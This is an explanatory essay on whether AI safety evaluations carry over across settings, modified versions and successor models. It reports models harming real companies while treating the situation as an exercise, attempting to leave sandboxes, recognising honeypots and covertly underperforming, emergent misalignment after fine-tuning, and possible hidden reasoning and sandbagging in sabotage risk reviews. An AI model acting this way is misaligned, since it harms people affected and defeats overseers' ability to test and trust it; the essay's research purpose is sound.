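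Nobody had designed these exercises to test alignment, but they are useful evidence because they show what the models did to real people while possibly treating the situation as an exercise. They also suggest that "awareness of a test" covers two different things. A model may pick up signs that someone is judging its conduct, as in peralice's experiment, which seems likely to make a bad model look good. It may also pick up signs that its actions have no real consequences. This can make it look worse than it would in ordinary use, and is also dangerous in itself if the model is wrong about the consequences.

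### What Mythos 5 treated as real

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had been too confident about the models' beliefs because its only evidence was the models' own statements.

The company compared what Mythos 5 wrote during the incident with how other copies of the model judged the same evidence. The copies saw each piece of output separately, without the events that led up to it, and labelled 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps.

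Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it said that the target might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger signs that it was real raised that share to 88%, but the share in which Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45%. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

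The replays count against Anthropic's July explanation, because signs that the situation was real should have reduced the harmful actions if a mistaken belief had been the whole cause. They also suggest another cause, which the company calls momentum. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

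The model's answers to questions about harm also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told that the answer would stay private. Anthropic considers this a modest effect, but it is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of whether it thought it was in a test.

### Better training or a different guess about the setting?

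Anthropic rebuilt the hacking exercise as a simulation to see how other models would behave. It also added programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the model.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
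| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model rather than the starting point of a steady improvement. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over the older models.

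Anthropic thinks better training explains at least part of the change. Partway through training Mythos 5, it produced a version with some tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for giving up when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because staff found that version more usable. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from a checkpoint in the middle of the original run, using a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both models started from the same checkpoint, so this is fairly good evidence that training affects the score.

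But the scores came from simulated tests, and Anthropic admits that it can't separate the effect of training from the models' conclusions about the setting. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which in these tests was correct. The overall rate of harm was therefore

(share of runs in which the model concludes that something is fake) × (share of those runs in which it then does serious harm)

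According to Anthropic, both shares were lower for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5. The first could have fallen only because the newer models found the simulation more convincing. The fall in the second is better evidence of a real change in behaviour, because that share covers only runs in which the model had decided that something was fake. Even so, the newer models may more often have recognised that their conduct was being tested and not said so.

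Replaying the original incidents partly avoids this difficulty, because those transcripts contain evidence from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5.1 declined to continue in about 85% of replays, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 declined every time at that point, but it almost never declined in the research model's transcript. The newer models were also continuing another model's work for a single step, so the replays do not show what they would have done from the beginning.

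UK AISI has not attributed the good results in its own tests to either training or awareness of being tested. Souly and colleagues say that awareness complicates their clean results, and AISI describes its evidence about what Mythos 5 believed during the incident as mixed. That caution seems right, because few of these experiments vary training and awareness separately. Anthropic has shown that training can improve a model's scores, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the model believes are real.

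### Reasons to trust a good record anyway

A model can recognise a test and behave the same way regardless. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles. Fable 5.1's cheating hardly changed when the prompt described the task as a benchmark. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named the organisations testing it and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", but it still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed. Recognising a test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will pass it. But Fable 5.2 reacted to being told about the benchmark quite differently from Fable 5.1, so a developer can't assume that if one version behaves the same when told it is being tested, the next will too.

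Testers can also try to make tests that models can't recognise. Souly and colleagues came close for everyday programming, where models called real sessions tests about as often as they did simulated ones. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would then also behave well in much of its real work, where it would often suspect one. Such tests can therefore support claims about routine misbehaviour, such as cutting corners in ordinary code. They are much less useful for predicting what a model would do with a rare chance to cause serious damage, because that situation is hard to stage convincingly.

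The most promising reply is to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its awareness of being tested. Cheema calls a model "evaluation invariant" to the extent that it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found patterns of internal activity associated with test awareness in models with openly available weights. The researchers then strengthened or weakened those patterns and measured the effect on the models' performance on safety tasks. If a model with a clean record behaves no worse when the patterns are weakened, it has passed a more severe test, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised tests would probably have failed.

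Altering a model's internal activity can mismeasure the effect of test awareness, because the change may affect more than awareness and the researchers may have found only one of several ways the model recognises tests. Comparing prompts is simpler, but the model could still have recognised the unannounced version of peralice's honeypot as a test. If Fable 5.2 sometimes did, the 27-point difference understates how much its behaviour depends on awareness.

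Santos-Grueiro tried to stop models from behaving differently when tested. Further training penalised them for representing whether they were being tested in a form that a simple detector could read. This suppressed the bad behaviour in small experiments on flattery, leaks of private data and hidden triggers for insecure code. With the hidden triggers, however, the behaviour could disappear while the detector could still tell whether the model was being tested. In some experiments the behaviour vanished and then came back as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such training makes test-dependent behaviour harder to learn but can't guarantee that it has gone.

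### Misreading bad behaviour

Researchers can misinterpret failures as easily as passes. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compared studies of AI "scheming" with research from the 1970s on whether apes could learn language. Some of the ape researchers had read too much into a few striking signs from animals they knew well. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies make similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions, and describing a model's output in terms of motives and desires that the experiment didn't test.

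A model that writes about deceiving its developers may be following a suggestion in the prompt or continuing the kind of story the prompt resembles. To show more than that, researchers need to check whether the behaviour disappears when they remove the suggestion, and how often it occurs across many runs. Souly and colleagues found by reading the transcripts that their AI grader had reported sabotage that hadn't happened.

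The same criticism applies in part to Anthropic's 82%. An AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour in those runs, and the company doesn't know how often real users create comparable conditions. It warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed set of tasks would produce. The criticism is harder to apply to the incidents, because no auditor was provoking the models and the affected companies were real. The explanation for the incidents is still disputed. Anthropic's September account, in which Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, also attributes something like a motive to the model. This account has better support than the July one because the company compared replays with and without particular evidence, but Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

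## Does a pass carry over to a modified version of the same model?

The hospital that fine-tuned Heron on its letters might also compress the model so that it runs on the hospital's own computers. People would still call the result Heron. Whether the original model's passes still apply to it depends on which property each evaluation tested.

### The same in which respect?

Companies often shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six small open models with less compressed ones. In nine versions, answer quality on ordinary requests held steady or improved, but the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B, the quality score rose by 8 points and the refusal rate fell by 68.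 A company that tested only answer quality would have approved that version.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's capability without much changing its safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on tasks such as school mathematics. The two largest generally got a little better at the tasks but gave harmful answers about as often as before. Whether a fine-tuned model counts as the same model therefore depends on the claim being made about it.

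Two versions of a model count as the same for a given claim if the change between them doesn't affect anything the claim depends on. A change can affect those things even if the model keeps its name and most of its weights.

### The small-change premise

Anyone who relies on an old pass for a modified system usually assumes that a small change in weights or instructions makes only a small change in the tested behaviour. For weights, this can be written as

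|R(θ + δ) − R(θ)| ≤ L × ‖δ‖

Here θ is the original weights, δ is the change to them, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and R is the rate of bad behaviour. L is the most R can change per unit of ‖δ‖. The premise is reassuring only if L is small.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested the models on knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance, then collapsed. They call the flat region a basin, an idea that *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) had introduced for safety. Basins differ by property, and Mistral's was much smaller for safety than for basic abilities, so a change could damage its safety while leaving its general knowledge intact.

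Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that, for one model, moving a given small distance left the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions. But when they searched for the worst direction, even the smallest step they tried destroyed all the model's abilities. L is therefore close to zero in most directions and very large in a few.

Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction, and some directions do more damage than others. The official long-context version of one model had moved in a direction about as harmless as a random one, but training on a general set of questions and answers moved the weights in a more damaging direction. Ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed the model's safety, while its mathematics and coding abilities survived. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that many small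 updates might stay inside a basin that one large step would leave. But small updates in the same direction add up, so a developer should compare each new version with the one that passed the original tests, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

For instructions, even stating the premise is harder, because there is no agreed measure of how different two prompts are. Adding the word "not" changes very little text but can reverse an instruction's meaning.

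### Compression

Compression is a clean test of the premise because researchers can compare its effects with those of random changes of exactly the same size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) makes this comparison for three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of prompts written to get round safety training, and a standard 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, produced harmful content more often than the original in a test where the reply had already begun to comply, in 24.2% of cases compared with 18.0%. Based on human labels for a sample of the replies, the increase was larger, at about 19 points, with a wide margin of error.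 The third model showed no significant change.

Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors, which kept their size but destroyed their pattern. Individual shuffles changed the models' results by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Applying half the real error to Llama produced roughly half the effect (5.8 points instead of 10.3). So behaviour changed gradually, as the premise requires, but the size of the change in the weights didn't predict how much behaviour would change or in which direction. Another common 4-bit format didn't change either model's results, and Kadadekar also found that it changed refusals by less than 3 points.

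### Harmless fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets with all safety-related questions removed. Every combination of model and dataset led to substantially more unsafe requests being fulfilled. The results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, the resulting models fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, so testing one fine-tuned copy doesn't establish how another copy made the same way will behave.

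When one of the models was trained on its own answers to the same questions, its safety declined much less than when it was trained on the new answers. This suggests the decline comes mainly from the unfamiliar content or style of the new answers, and less from fine-tuning itself.

A year later, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, an overlapping team, got milder results. Safety generally got worse early in training and then recovered. Only the smallest of their four models ended up less safe on average, and one that had started out fairly unsafe improved. Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained to answer with a single letter did the same when asked dangerous questions, and an AI judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Harmless fine-tuning can clearly weaken refusals, but these results don't give developers a standard amount by which to lower their confidence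 in an old pass.

### Emergent misalignment

A narrow change in training can have broad effects on a model's behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

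The original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they showed the effect well. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two of the experiment's controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So fine-tuning on code didn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment, even when the code was insecure.

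Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same fields did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers also produced the effect.

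The effect isn't universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and measured how much worse the insecure version behaved. Only two models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early would have avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The problem looks manageable for developers who check for it, but a company that tests its fine-tuning on a small model may miss a problem that appears when it fine-tunes a large one.

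Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the fine-tuned model behaved worse on test prompts that were more similar to the training data. They measured similarity using the original model's internal activity, and the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so behaviour on a single prompt is probably less predictable.

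This pattern can make a retest misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the instructions made the same questions look like the coding data, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

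Repairs have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misbehaviour when the prompts resembled the original code. They also found it in a GPT-4.1 model trained on the teaching version of the data, which had looked harmless in the original study. If the hospital retests its fine-tuned Heron, it should therefore include tasks that resemble its training letters, because the old test set may contain none.

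### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Changing a model's instructions can alter its behaviour just as much, and takes effect immediately. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the software around Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. According to Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that this update caused the behaviour, not the underlying language model.

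xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. Its account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, names three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. The last two could appear in the instructions of almost any chatbot.

xAI had an obvious interest in blaming an update that it could remove. Elon Musk, who owns the company, was less reassuring about the model. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reports. xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false,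 offensive things on X?* That makes it harder to be sure which change did what. The two explanations are compatible, since instructions can only bring out behaviour that the weights make possible. If xAI is right about the update, a test of Grok on 6 July could have been accurate and still have been no guide to its behaviour two days later.

### Teams of agents

A customer can also leave Heron unchanged and have several copies work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same Claude model.

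In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which of 100 invented patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

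Teams mostly made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to build a news recommender that traded off page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Neither a model's results when working alone nor its team results on one task reliably predicted how a team would do on another.

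Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers kept to their own parts of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data or notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. For the recommender, the same explanation consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

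Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

The study covers only Claude models and tasks designed to force a trade-off, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary work. *Worse Together* (2026) found a related problem in four other settings, where several users often did worse when each had their own agent than when they shared one coordinator. The size of that gap varied, and users sometimes did better with separate agents.

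A system can therefore be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. Each programmer reasonably stayed within its assignment, and testing the agents one at a time would have shown nothing wrong. Combining models can also add dangerous capabilities. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used several models, each safe by itself, for harmful tasks that none of them could do reliably alone.

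### When a pass can carry over

Many modifications have little effect, so treating every one as a new model would be wasteful. In Kadadekar's tests, the milder forms of compression changed refusals by less than 3 points, and most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models didn't become consistently misaligned after training on insecure code.

Developers can also rerun the old tests after each change, which software engineers call regression testing. Asking both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If a share c of the n answers changes from good to bad or the reverse, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is at most about

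1.96 × √(c/n)

If the original and modified models answer the same 400 questions and 10% of the answers change, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their overall rates is about 3 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,800 questions. The comparison should be between overall rates because individual answers are unstable. Kaya found that even very mild compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rate hardly moved.

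A regression test would probably have caught Grok's behaviour, which users saw within hours. But a regression test can find only the kinds of failure it checks for, and someone has to know the system has changed in order to run it. By xAI's account, it brought back the old instructions by accident, so nobody would have thought to retest.

### A claim about a range of versions

A developer can also state in advance which modifications a claim covers, then test a sample of them. Suppose Heron's developer lets customers fine-tune the model only through its own service, with fixed settings and no more than 10,000 documents. Customers can change the instructions only by filling in a template. The claim doesn't cover compressed copies or teams of agents. The developer picks 59 customers' versions at random and gives each one 500 simulated jobs, some modelled on that customer's documents. None opens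 a confidential file.

Call a version bad if it opens such files in at least 1% of jobs. If the jobs are independent, a bad version has at most a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of a clean record, or about 0.7%. If 5% of the versions in the range were bad, the chance that all 59 would pass is at most

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.007)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the versions in the range are bad. The test takes 29,500 simulated jobs.

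This is much better than assuming small changes are harmless, but with 2,000 customers, about 100 versions could still be bad. It is also weak evidence about a customer who chooses documents to make Heron misbehave, since a random sample of ordinary customers may include no such customer.

For deliberate misuse, testers can look for the most dangerous modified version instead of a typical one. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and in hacking. The fine-tuned models still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. If OpenAI came close to the best that an attacker could do, the result should also cover milder modifications.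 Getting that close is the elicitation problem again, and it becomes harder as outsiders' techniques and tools improve.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights greatly widens the range of possible modifications, because the developer no longer controls what people do with the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing should therefore cover a "reasonable range" of ways a malicious person could modify it. A claim that good behaviour survives such modifications would be much harder to defend, since even brief training on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals.

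People modify models very often, mostly without malicious intent. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models on public hubs. Some were adapted for coding or cybersecurity, and some had makers who deliberately removed the refusals. People can also compress, combine or retrain these derivatives, so the original developer may never hear of most versions in use. The developer also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas xAI could switch Grok off after 16 hours.

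*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for each release, with a notice that the tested properties apply only to that release and "do not automatically transfer" to derivatives. The makers of derivatives would have to redo the evaluations. The notice describes the evidence accurately, but the requirement to re-evaluate depends on thousands of small developers running tests that many of them lack the money and expertise to do well.

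## Can results on today's models support claims about their successors?

A compressed or fine-tuned copy of Heron starts from weights that somebody has tested, but Heron 2 doesn't, because its developer trains it separately. The developer may still have to make claims about Heron 2 before it exists, for instance to decide how much protection it will need.

One way to support a claim about a future model is to plot the scores of past models and extend the line, which is a trend forecast. Another is an argument from predecessors: Heron behaved well and Heron 2 will be made in much the same way, so Heron 2 will probably behave well too. People mostly use trend forecasts for abilities, which they expect to change, and arguments from predecessors for conduct, which they hope will stay the same. A steep trend in ability can weaken an argument from predecessors, because it makes a successor less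 like the models before it.

### Scaling laws

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in a text, a stage called pretraining. To measure how badly a model predicts, developers take the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, calculate −ln p, and average this over many tokens. The result is the model's loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and weights. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 wrote such a scaling law as

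L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the amount of computation, c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and a and b come from fitting the curve to smaller models. If b is 0.05, roughly what Kaplan's team found, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the loss above c. OpenAI fitted its curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

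That forecast was impressive, but the curve holds for only one way of training. A forecaster still has to guess how much computation a company will use and whether it will find a better method.

Models with similar loss can also differ in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

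### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. As models get larger, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Extrapolating from the small models' scores could not have predicted the rise.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and it scores a point only if every step is right. Its chance of scoring is then p^k, if the steps are independent. For a network attack with 20 steps, this gives:

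| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left-hand column could rise steadily from one model to the next while the right-hand column seemed to jump suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring.

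Who was right matters less for safety, because the harm usually depends on the whole attack succeeding. If Heron gets each of an attack's 20 steps right 80% of the time, it has a 63% chance of failing all 40 of its attacks. If Heron 2 gets each step right 95% of the time, it will succeed in about 14 out of 40. A developer who had recorded how many steps Heron completed would have some warning of this. If all 40 attacks failed and the developer had recorded only break-ins, there would be no useful trend to extrapolate.

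### From no successes to every completed run

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, whose builders had hardened its network and had not deliberately planted a way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both newer models had compromised it unaided in every completed run, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

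The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-run company. But it does show that Sol's failures were not a reliable sign that OpenAI's next model would fail too.

There had been a warning in April, though, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. So the kind of precursor that Barnett and Thiergart say developers have to count on did appear, at most eight months earlier. That is enough time for a developer who tests every few weeks to notice it, but an annual review would be too infrequent.

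### When the trend itself changes

Forecasters can avoid the problem of zeros by using a measure that rises gradually, such as METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points to go on. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. If the horizon starts at one hour, this revision raises the forecast for two years later from about 11 hours to about 116.

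Whether a trend has changed can also depend on the measure. The research organisation Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on working under such limits.

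The sharpest recent break in trend is in pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Extending the old line nine months from February would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, but the fall on the new line was about 0.12.

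People disagree about what caused the break, and their explanations lead to different forecasts. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep part of the line reflects a company catching up and should flatten. If AI is speeding up the research, the line could stay steep or get steeper. Measurement error could also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this worry from the philosopher Toby Ord and mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and a change to tokens in 2024 seems unlikely to explain a break in 2026.

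A sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't mean that dangerous abilities are growing seven times as fast. Two broad indices of capability showed no such change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR researchers' hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. No one can reliably convert loss into particular skills, either. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point as OpenAI's loss fell.

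Forecasters often seem able to predict roughly how much better the next model will be overall, as long as the company doesn't change its methods. Such a forecast is useful for deciding how soon to test again, but it is much weaker evidence that the next model will still be unable to do some specific dangerous thing.

### Anthropic's pilot report of 2025

Arguments from predecessors are usually informal, but Anthropic set one out in detail, along with its limits, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It describes the exercise as practice for a safety argument that company policy might later require. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable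 on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Some of the evidence about Opus 4 came from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic estimated the increase in effective compute between the two models and judged it too small to produce a dramatic change in abilities or style of reasoning. People had used Sonnet 3.7 widely, and researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous objectives in it. They had found no viable attempt at sabotage. Anthropic's models had also shown no major changes in behaviour between internal testing and high-stakes use. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well only in tests, some difference should have appeared after release.

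Anthropic used the same reasoning against sandbagging. Its models had been getting more reliable gradually. For Opus 4 to be faking its mistakes, models would have had to go very quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and both able and willing to fake unreliability. This argument is good when the steps between models are small, but it is weaker when a single generation can go from never beating a cyber range to beating it every time.

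Anthropic didn't claim that its conclusion would hold for whatever it built next. It wrote that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", and it gave examples of circumstances that would put a later model outside the report's scope unless someone investigated further. These are some of them:

| Assumption | Example of what would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains worth five times the computation |
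| The alignment audit still works | Reasoning abilities at least three months ahead of Opus 4, at the pace of early 2025 |
| Tests of sabotage skills still work | A new method that halves Opus 4's failure rate on one of them |
| Someone has audited the model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model without at least a partial repeat of the audit |
| People can see what the model does | Use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have any real view of it |

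Opus 4.1 fell within the scope, but only after Anthropic had given it a shorter audit of its own, so the argument from predecessors reduced the amount of testing but didn't replace it. The scope properly excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the evidence didn't fit because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models were more aware of being tested. But Anthropic had already released both models by the time it finished the report in late October, so the evidence, then about two months old, no longer covered the company's newest models.

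### METR's reservations in 2025

Anthropic gave METR confidential material and asked it to review the pilot report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low and thought it would also be low for other models within the stated scope.

METR's main disagreement was about what Opus 4 could do without writing down its reasoning. Hiding a complex plan might be too hard for it, but recognising a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could have taught the model to recognise tests this way. Training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning could also teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that it might not have been.

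The direct evidence about Opus 4's goals looked thin, but METR decided that this didn't change the conclusion, citing "experience with previous models" and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Both reasons were sensible in 2025. But the case for treating the models as similar relied partly on Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation Opus 4 had used than its predecessors, which METR could not directly verify.

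### Experience with earlier models in 2026

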